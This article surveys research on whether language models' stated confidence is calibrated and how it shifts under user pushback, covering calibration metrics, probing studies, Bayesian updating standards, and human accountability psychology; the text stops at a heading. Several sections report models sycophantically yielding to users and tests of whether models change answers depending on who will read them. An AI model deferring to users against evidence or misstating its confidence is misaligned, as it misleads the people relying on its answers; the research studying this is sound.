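# Does the confidence that language models state stay calibrated under social and accountability pressure?

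## Stated confidence and how its calibration is measured

A language model's stated confidence is the probability or rating it gives, in words or digits, for its own answer being right. For example, a model may reply "90%" or "almost certain" when asked how sure it is. Research papers usually call this "verbalized" or "verbal" confidence. Getting it requires no access to the model's internals, so for many commercial systems it is the only measure of confidence an outsider can obtain.

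People act on the confidence that language models state. A physician who sees "95%" next to a model's diagnosis will probably order fewer tests than one who sees "55%", and that makes sense only if answers given at 95% are right about 95% of the time. Calibration is this agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Most studies measure it in a neutral setting, with one question, one answer and one stated confidence. Real conversations also contain pressure, which is anything other than evidence that pushes a model towards an answer or a level of confidence, such as a user who disagrees, claims authority, flatters, threatens or demands a justification. Whether a model stays calibrated under pressure is hard to judge without knowing how well calibrated it was beforehand and what its stated confidence measures.

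Asking language models to state their confidence is a recent practice. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its uncertainty. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues obtained usable confidence estimates from chat models by prompting alone. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes the 2023 result as showing that stated confidence can be better calibrated than the model's own token probabilities but remains too high with simple prompts.

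### Four signals of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least four different quantities, and results about one often don't hold for another. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a model answers "Canberra".

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. If it answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, the likelihood of the answer is the probability it gave to the tokens in "Canberra". This is easy to interpret in a multiple-choice test, where the listed options are the only answers being compared. In free text, the likelihood reflects confidence in the phrasing as well as in the fact. A model might split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" even if it has no doubt about the city.

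A second method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of the word "True" without letting the model write anything. The usual name is P(True). *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), which adapts a protocol that Kadavath and colleagues published in 2022, computes it as

P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False)

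where each ℓ is the raw score the model gives to that word and σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses P(True) alongside P(IK), for "I know", which comes from asking the model whether it knows the answer before it has given one. Neither is a probability of being right, that paper cautions, until someone has recalibrated it on questions with known answers.

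Anyone with access to the model's internals can also train a probe. This is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that pass between its layers, to predict whether the answer is right. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how these signals diverge over the turns of a conversation, warns that a probe can also learn the task on its own instead of revealing what the model has encoded.

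Unlike all of these, stated confidence is ordinary output. The model writes "90%" the same way it writes anything else, so the number can be affected by the wording of the request and by whatever training has taught the model about how a confident reply sounds. Yet according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), most benchmarks use a single prompt template to elicit confidence, on the assumption that the phrasing makes no difference.

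### Ten answers, scored

A small invented example illustrates the standard measures. Two models give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in the confidence they state.

| Answer | Outcome | Model A states | Model B states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.6 |
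| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Perfect calibration means that, for every level of confidence p, a share p of the answers at that level is right. Model A misses this twice: its 0.9 answers are right 80% of the time and its 0.6 answers 40% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns such misses into one figure. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

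ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, aₖ is the bin's accuracy and cₖ is its mean confidence. Model A's ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Model B has a single bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero.

Model B is perfectly calibrated by this measure, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so it can't help someone choose which four of the ten answers to double-check. It lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones whatever its average level. Discrimination is usually scored by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines this as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the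 right one has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Model A ranks 12 correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 backwards, so it scores 17 out of 24, or about 0.71. Model B ties on all 24 and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, make the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always has zero ECE but never discriminates.

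The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better:

Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Model A has a Brier score of 0.225 and Model B has 0.24, so the overconfident but informative model does slightly better than the calibrated, uninformative one. This order makes sense because Model A's overconfidence is easy to correct. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can read its 0.9 as 0.8 and its 0.6 as 0.4, which reduces the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.20 and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Model B gives every answer the same confidence, so relabelling that value cannot rank its answers.

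A deployed system can be poorly calibrated and also fail to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and hardly varied, with an AUROC of 0.471 and an ECE of 70.1 points. Because the confidence stayed near 100, the large ECE mostly reflects the model's low accuracy, and the paper treats the AUROC as the more informative result.

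The choice of bins affects ECE, as *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) notes, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. A model whose 0.9 answers are right 80% of the time and whose 0.3 answers are right 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 if the two groups are binned separately, but zero if they are equal in size and share a bin. Smoothed versions avoid fixed bins. Scale AI uses models' stated confidence to compute a root-mean-square version for its leaderboard on the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam. This version counts large gaps more heavily than small ones. Calibration errors from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

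The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 0.7, its expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 0.9 raises the penalty to 0.25, and stating 1.0 raises it to 0.30. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring, the model would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.0, so that rule rewards exaggeration. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, since Model B gets a perfect result with an uninformative answer. Whether a scoring rule is proper matters most when developers use the score as a training reward.

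### What the stated number reports

These measures all treat stated confidence as the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. Several papers from 2026 examined whether models compute such an estimate when they state their confidence.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it or forms an assessment while answering and retrieves it later. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google (their employer), they copied activations from one question to another at the line break just after the answer. When they copied activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The effect appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the position where the model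 writes its rating. The model thus seems to store an assessment right after answering, before anything in the text indicates that a rating will be needed, and to retrieve it on request. This stored assessment accounted for much variation in stated confidence that token likelihoods did not. When the researchers scrambled the answer and then restored the stored assessment, only part of the original confidence returned, so other pathways probably contribute.

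*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares how well stated confidence predicts whether a model's answer is right and whether the model will stand by it. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose either to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain with "I don't know". Across all models, question sets and prompts, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 AUROC on average. Token likelihood predicted abstention and correctness about equally well.

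Kumaran found evidence against a purely mechanical explanation for this gap in the four models that answered without a reasoning step (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B). If stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstained whenever the estimate fell below some cut-off, confidence would predict abstention better than correctness. Under that explanation, removing everything stated confidence shared with token likelihood should leave only noise. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. This argument depends on token likelihood being a good stand-in for the model's evidence. Token likelihood was a better guide to correctness than stated confidence for these four models, but it was a poor guide for the reasoning models, where stated confidence separated right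 from wrong answers better in four of the seven available comparisons. The gap also appeared in reasoning models, but the case against the mechanical explanation is weaker there. Some extra agreement between a rating and a commit decision is also unsurprising, because both are verdicts a model gives on an answer placed in front of it. That would explain the gap without making the rating a better guide to correctness.

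Internal evidence supports the same conclusion. In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted the later choice to commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same position reached about 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01 (0 is a right angle).

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the direction in a model's activations that predicts stated confidence with the direction that predicts accuracy. They tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In Qwen, a probe on activations from a prompt that never mentioned confidence predicted how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted stated confidence,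 and the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Adding the confidence direction to the activations shifted stated confidence as intended. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama's mean stated confidence was 45% without intervention, 18% with a strong downward push and 86% with a strong upward push.

Miao and Ungar conclude that these models encode how likely they are to be right but do not report it accurately. Their correction method, which reads the accuracy probe and steers the stated number to match it, supports this conclusion: it cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The right angle between the two directions is weak evidence on its own, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. The angle also depended on the measure and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed each direction as a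 difference between group averages, the cosine rose to +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and fell to −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply. In models of this size, the two directions therefore seem only loosely connected.

A model's confidence also affects its behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, then shifted its activations along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence trials. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. However, they derived the confidence signal from token likelihoods and defined it as confidence in the best answer minus confidence in abstaining,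 so some of the effect on abstention was built into the definition. They used stated confidence only as a predictor. It improved predictions of abstention beyond token likelihood alone in all four models tested, although it was a worse guide than token likelihood to which answers were right. In Kumaran's commitment study, which tested the causal role of stated confidence itself, steering Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that token likelihood does not share also changed how often the model abstained.

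Together, these experiments suggest that a model's stated confidence reflects something like how readily it will stand by an answer, along with some information about whether the answer is correct. The distinction may not matter much in a calm exchange, since the two are usually correlated. It matters more when a user pushes back without new evidence. Such pressure may well change how readily the model defends its answer, and its stated confidence would then change even though the answer is no more or less likely to be correct. This is an inference, since none of these experiments applied any pressure.

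### How calibrated models are without pressure

Results from the second half of 2026 range from nearly perfect to very poor, sometimes for the same model.

The most encouraging results come from a visual task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 198 portraits to 19 models, which judged each one real or AI-generated and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Among the 14 models tested in June, Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap between mean confidence (87.5) and accuracy (58.3%), at 29 points. Three others (GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were underconfident by 3 to 7 points. Of the five models added in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate of all, had a gap of 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

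A gap of 0.1 does not imply an ECE near zero, because it is a difference between two averages, and overconfidence on some images can offset underconfidence on others. Discrimination improved less. In most June models, mean confidence on right answers was within two points of mean confidence on wrong ones; the difference was 8.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.3 for Claude Fable 5. Their Brier scores, 0.073 and 0.070, were the best in the study, but an accurate model can score almost as well without discriminating between right and wrong answers. A model that is right 92% of the time and states 92% confidence for every image would score 0.074.

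GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration looks quite different on document work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six frontier models 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents. Each question was asked three times with only the relevant files and three times with those files buried among irrelevant ones. With only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or above for all 123 of its answers. Its mean confidence was 98.5, but its accuracy was 82.9%. Claude Fable 5's answers in the same confidence band had a mean confidence of 94.5 and were right 94.8% of the time, which is close to ideal calibration. When the relevant files were buried, the gap between its confidence and accuracy was 4.6 points.

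In the buried condition, the six models stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers. The original grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, and a provisional rescoring after human review lowers the share to about 50%. The share is also weak evidence about calibration by itself, because even a perfectly calibrated model that mostly states 90 will have most of its errors at 90. The 16-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of overconfidence. Together with the portrait result, it suggests that a model's calibration depends on the task, so a good result on one task is a poor guide to the next.

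Models also differ in whether they are underconfident or overconfident. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of their authors. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%, and DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%. The test used only three texts, chosen because their style misleads about the writer's age, so these results illustrate the difference but don't estimate how either model behaves in general.

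Overconfidence can also be large when a model predicts its success at a task it has not yet attempted. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the mean forecast was 0.617, but the model settled only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that results from forecasting 0.5 for every problem. Part of the excess comes from the design, since keeping only problems with high forecasts tends to keep the overestimates. A forecast made before an attempt also differs from confidence in a finished answer. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, almost the same as Model A's in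 the table. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more and 5 of the other 70, so the forecasts could have helped a mathematician decide where to start, even though they were much too high.

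## What it means for confidence to be stable under pressure

A user's message may lead a model to revise its answer, its confidence or both. The model's confidence is stable under pressure if it changes as much as the evidence in the message warrants, and no more. This definition allows for revision because users are sometimes right, and a model that never revised its confidence would have to ignore them.

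### How far a user's opinion should move a model

For simple cases Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 80% sure of A. Its odds on A are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The user then says B. If users of this kind are right a share r of the time, they will say B with probability r when B is correct and with probability 1 − r when A is correct. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities:

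odds on A after the message = 4 × (1 − r) / r

If such users are right 60% of the time, the odds fall to 2.67 and confidence in A should fall to about 73%. If they are right 90% of the time, it should fall to about 31%, so the model should answer B. If they are right 50% of the time, their opinion carries no information and confidence should stay at 80%. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) turns this into a rule for answers: the model should switch only if the source's reliability r exceeds the model's own confidence p.

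The calculation depends on r being the user's accuracy on all questions of this kind. If a developer instead finds from the logs that users are right in 60% of the cases where they contradict the model, confidence in A should be 40% with no further calculation, because the 60% figure already accounts for the model's track record. The rule also assumes that the user and the model make mistakes independently. A source that is right half the time is uninformative only when there are two options. On a ten-option question, if its errors are spread evenly, it names any particular wrong option less than 6% of the time, so it is nine times as likely to name an option when that option is correct as when it is wrong.

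### Repetition, titles, threats, praise and "are you sure?"

The reliability of a real message is usually unknown, so it helps to ask how much more often users would send that message if the model were wrong than if it were right. The rates below are invented to show the reasoning.

When a user repeats a claim, the repetition adds almost no evidence, because someone who has said B once will probably say it again whether or not it is true. If a model counted each repetition as a new opinion from someone who is right 60% of the time, its confidence in its own answer would fall from 80% to 73%, 64%, 54% and then 44%, and it would change its answer just because the user repeated the claim. Repetition may provide a little evidence. If people repeat 90% of their correct claims and 80% of their mistaken ones, the second message should lower the model's confidence from 73% to 70%.

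**The user claims to be a doctor.** The model can't check this, but the claim still deserves some weight. Suppose half of the people who make it are doctors, and that doctors are right 90% of the time on such questions and everyone else 60%. The claimant is then right 75% of the time, so the model's confidence should fall to 57% and its answer should stay the same. A title should affect confidence only to the extent that it indicates accuracy. Yang and Yeung presented Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a senior expert who disagreed with it and whose audited accuracy on similar two-answer cases was 50%. Without further training, the model kept its answer only 44% of the time.

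**The user threatens or praises the model.** If people are as likely to threaten a model when it is right as when it is wrong, a threat is no evidence about the answer. It may be a reason to check the work again, but the probability stays at 80% unless the check finds something. General praise is no evidence either. But "Yes, that's correct" is an opinion about the answer, and from a user who is right 60% of the time, it should raise confidence from 80% to 86%.

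If users ask "are you sure?" after 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a model that was 80% confident should drop to 73% when asked. An objection from someone who is right 60% of the time should have the same effect. If an app sends the question automatically after every answer, the model's confidence should stay at 80%. The question doesn't suggest another answer, so it seldom justifies changing the answer by itself.

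Nobody knows these rates exactly in ordinary conversation, so *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether an update is warranted, without assuming that models follow it. The standard is clearest at the extremes, where a threat should barely change confidence and a reliable correction should change it a lot, whatever the exact rates.

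### Patterns of failure

Answers and confidence can go wrong separately. The table starts from 100 answers that a model states at 80%, of which 80 are right.

| After pushback | Answers right | Stated confidence | Error in confidence | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes, and nothing should | 80 of 100 | 80% | none | 0.16 |
| Answers flip, confidence stays high | 55 of 100 | 80% | 25 points too high | 0.31 |
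| Answers stay, confidence sinks | 80 of 100 | 50% | 30 points too low | 0.25 |
| Neither moves after a good correction | 8 of 26 | 80% | 49 points too high | 0.46 |

In the row where answers flip, 30 right answers turn wrong and 5 wrong ones turn right, which leaves 55 of 100 right. If no other answers change, the 35 flipped answers are right 14% of the time and the 65 unchanged ones 77% of the time, so almost all of the overstatement is in the flipped answers. Stating 55% for every answer would make average confidence match accuracy, but the Brier score would still be 0.25, because the model has 25 fewer correct answers than before and changing its stated confidence doesn't correct them.

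A study that counts only changed answers misses drops in confidence when the answers stay the same. These drops still matter to the user, because a physician who acts only on answers stated with at least 70% confidence would now set aside all 80 correct ones. *Not One Belief* found a case of this kind in Qwen2.5-7B, whose stated confidence fell when the user simply asked it to answer again, although its accuracy stayed flat.

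The last row describes a model that is too rigid. Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time reviews all 100 answers, again with two options each. It disagrees with 8 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. The model is right on 31% of these 26 answers, as Bayes' rule gave above. If it switched its answer on all 26, it would end up with 90 correct answers. If it ignored the source, it would stay at 80 correct answers and still state 80% confidence in the 26 disputed ones, most of which are wrong.

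### Accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones

A flip rate alone doesn't show whether a model resists only bad suggestions or all suggestions. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) therefore also measures correction selectivity, the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. A model that accepted 90% of correct suggestions and 85% of incorrect ones would seem responsive but would mostly just be agreeing. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items based on 272 distinct questions, in eight domains and at three levels of difficulty. It applies three kinds of pressure (doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion), each in three fixed wordings. Sinha tested seven widely used assistants and found that willingness to update does not by itself imply selectivity.

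A selectivity score partly measures a model's prior knowledge. If a user writes "I think it's C" in the same words whether C is right or wrong, the model can be selective only if it already has some information about C. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since an option to which the model had assigned 18% needs less support to become its top answer than one to which it had assigned 1%. But a model that gives the user's opinion sensible weight can still score badly because it lacks knowledge. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging an update by the support available when the model made it, because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported guess is sometimes right.

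Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, varied whether the user offered evidence. After the model's first answer, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or supplied a reference note with evidence for the right one. The researchers then trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure without evidence, which often made the models less responsive to evidence too. In the most striking case, Llama 3.1 8B on fact-checking questions, yielding to pressure fell by 33 points, but the rate at which evidence corrected wrong answers fell by about 50 points.

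Yang and Yeung found much the same when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of examples, some rewarding resistance to pressure and others rewarding following testimony. With no weight on following testimony, the model never switched for a reliable source and rejected a source with 50% reliability 85% of the time. With the highest weight, it followed the reliable source 97% of the time and never rejected the 50% source. The untrained model distinguished between the two sources better than either of these trained models, following the reliable source 67% of the time and rejecting the 50% source 52% of the time. None of these training examples rewarded attending to reliability. When Yang and Yeung added examples that stated the source's reliability and rewarded a switch only if r exceeded p, 84% of the model's decisions followed the Bayesian rule, up from 64% before training.

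Recent commercial models show the same trade-off. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted an answer that conflicted with their own. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time when the user endorsed the answer and 27% when a credible source such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool did. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would score far better on a test that counted only deference to users, but it must have rejected many good corrections, because on half of the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested one was correct.

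### BASIL and the reliability of stated priors

All of these tests score answers. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, score probabilities, and they do it without needing to know the right answer. They ask a model how likely an outcome X is (the prior), how likely it is given some evidence E (the posterior), and how likely E would be if X were true and if it were false. The prior and the last two estimates imply what the posterior should be:

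P*(X|E) = P(E|X) · P(X) / [P(E|X) · P(X) + P(E|not X) · (1 − P(X))]

If a model gives X a prior probability of 40%, and expects evidence E 60% of the time when X is true and 20% of the time when X is false, it should give X a probability of 67% after seeing E. If it states 85% instead, it is 18 percentage points above the posterior implied by its own estimates. The Bayesian error is the root mean square of these differences.

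Atwell and colleagues ask the model for its posterior in three conditions: nobody gives an opinion, a named third party predicts X, or the user predicts X. The third-party condition is a control, because any opinion might be evidence. They measure sycophancy as the extra shift in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) when the opinion comes from the user rather than the third party. The tasks are predicting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether they are culturally acceptable.

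All six models in the main results shifted more in response to the user's opinion than to the third party's. With direct questions, the extra shift was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, but 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. The total shift, compared with hearing no opinion, was 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini, which would be justified if users were right 54% and 60% of the time, respectively. The 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B would be justified if users were right 76% of the time. Because shifts of this size can be rational, the evidence of sycophancy is the difference between the responses to the user and the third party, and it is evidence only if the two are equally likely to be right.

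The models updated poorly by Bayesian standards even when no user gave an opinion. Their errors in that condition ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and adding the user's view changed them by no more than 0.06. The user's view increased the error where a model had already updated more than its own estimates implied, and reduced it where the model had updated too little. Atwell and colleagues describe the second case as right for the wrong reason. Much of this pattern follows from the definitions, since raising an estimate that is already too high must increase its error. The error measure also compares all three conditions with the same implied posterior, which gives the user's opinion no weight. A model that moved sensibly towards a well-informed user's view could therefore look less Bayesian than one that ignored it.

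A more basic objection to BASIL is that the stated confidence it uses as a prior may be unreliable. Kumaran's experiments suggest that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to stand by an answer better than it tracks correctness. Atwell and colleagues reply that Bayesian rationality concerns how beliefs change, whether or not they are correct. They treat the stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and assume nothing about what underlies them.

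BASIL is defensible as a test of consistency, but a consistent model can still mislead its users. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. When a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees, the model should move from 95% to 93%, and that update would count as correct under BASIL. A calibrated model would have started at 60% and ended at 50%. Some of the measured irrationality also comes from how the researchers ask for confidence. With no opinion present, GPT-4o mini's error was 0.20 when they asked directly for a probability and 0.42 when they asked how many times out of ten it would call the statement true. Where the right answers are known, researchers can avoid relying on the stated prior by comparing confidence with accuracy before and after each kind of pushback, and some studies of training now measure ECE turn by turn.

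Atwell and colleagues also propose remedies, one of which is to recalibrate the prior against known outcomes and then scale the odds of the stated posterior by the same factor as the prior odds. If outcomes given a prior of 80% occur 70% of the time, the prior odds fall from 4 to 2.33, and a posterior of 90% becomes 84%. This reduced Bayesian error, whereas correcting the prior alone increased it.

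They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with BayesSFT, which trains the model on its own most consistent posteriors, and with BayesDPO, which trains it to prefer the more consistent of two candidates. Both methods reduced Bayesian error, but their effect on sycophancy is less clear. BayesSFT cut the extra shift towards the user from 1.16 to 0.12, largely because the model began to follow third parties' opinions too, and their effect rose from −0.04 to 0.66. When the researchers asked each question five times, BayesSFT increased the total shift towards the user's opinion from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO reduced the total shift with both ways of asking.

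### Uncertainty or a wish to please

A model that gives up its answer too easily may be trying to please the user, or it may not have been sure of the answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, try to separate these explanations with a procedure they call MUSE. They relate the two explanations to an old distinction in social psychology between normative influence, where people yield to avoid conflict, and informational influence, where they yield because the other person may know better.

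MUSE first measures how much a model's answers vary when nobody is pushing. The researchers put each multiple-choice question to a model 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and computed the entropy of its choices:

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of attempts on which it chose option a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. In a separate conversation, the model chose from four options, then saw a new wrong option and had to keep its choice or switch. The table shows the average switch rates for seven models: GPT-5.4 and six open ones with 24 to 70 billion parameters.

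| Task | Same answer every time (H = 0) | Answers varied (H > 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switch answers more often when they are uncertain, and for some models the difference is large. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of economics questions when its answers had been unanimous and on 77% when they had varied. For GPT-5.4, the same comparison gives 14% and 30% on business questions, but 17% and 18% on diagnosis. However, uncertainty explains only a small part of the switching on most tasks. Leaving out every diagnosis question on which a model's answers had varied lowers the average switch rate only from 31.3% to 29.0%.

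Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", but their design can't establish that. Zero measured entropy doesn't prove certainty, because a model that gives a different answer 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of giving 100 identical answers. The paper also describes the entropy as taken over the original ten options, while the choice under pressure came from four. If so, a model that always picked the same wrong option may not have had that option among the four, and would then have been pressured to abandon an answer it had never preferred. More importantly, a model could be certain and still switch because it gives too much weight to any claim it reads, whoever makes it. A higher switch rate under uncertainty doesn't rule out sycophancy either. Bayes' rule predicts a higher rate, but a sycophantic model would also switch most easily when it was unsure of its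 answer.

Shapira and colleagues separated the explanations better by varying both who made the claim and who saw the reply. They tested two models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra), using questions that the models had answered correctly. The same false claim swayed the models far more often when it came from a credible source, and the effect grew as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When a user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often chose the source's. These results count against pleasing the user as the main explanation, since the user's opinion should then have swayed the models most. However, an unsupported claim did sway models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which agrees with BASIL.

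The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. The models had understood the instruction. They passed comprehension checks, and the experiment included a side task in which the best choice depended on who would receive the reply. The similar effect is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to win the reader's approval. It is weaker evidence about the behaviour's origin, because training on human approval could have produced a habit of agreement that persists when no user is watching.

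Experiments on two small open models also suggest that deferring to users and accepting correct information share a mechanism. Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models deferred less, but they also became less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. Their general abilities stayed largely intact.

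Neither the MUSE experiments nor the audience test asked models how confident they were. Adding that question would make it easier to tell whether a model has been persuaded or is only being agreeable. A persuaded model should give B a similar probability whether the user or a private grader will read the answer, and that probability should rise with the reliability of the source. A model that is only being agreeable might tell the user that B is almost certain and tell the grader that A is still more likely.

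## What accountability does to human judgement and confidence

People also adjust their answers to suit an audience, and psychologists have long tried to distinguish this from a real change of mind. Much of their research concerns accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgement to someone, as when a doctor presents a case to colleagues or an analyst has to explain a forecast to a minister. Experiments show that accountability sometimes makes people think harder and state more realistic levels of confidence. It can also make them more conformist or more stubborn, depending largely on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

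### Conformity, self-criticism and bolstering

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes earlier findings that seemed to conflict. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, probably because they wanted to look strong. Fox and Staw found that decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board. But in several of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their views paid more attention to evidence against their first impressions.

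The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed an explanation in 1985, the social contingency model, which assumes that people like to save mental effort. If they know what the audience thinks and have not committed themselves to a position, the easiest response is to adopt the audience's view. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they have to look for objections that anyone might raise, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position would look weak if they dropped it, so they put most of their effort into justifying it, which he calls defensive bolstering.

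Suppose a manager asks an analyst whether a new product will sell. If the analyst knows that the manager loves the product, she can simply say yes. If she doesn't know what the manager thinks, she has reason to consider why it might fail as well as why it might succeed. If she promised the board last month that it would sell, she will probably give a list of reasons why it will. The evidence about the product is the same in all three cases. People can also combine these responses, for example by guessing what an unfamiliar audience thinks, moving partway towards that view and preparing for objections.

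### Four issues and four audiences

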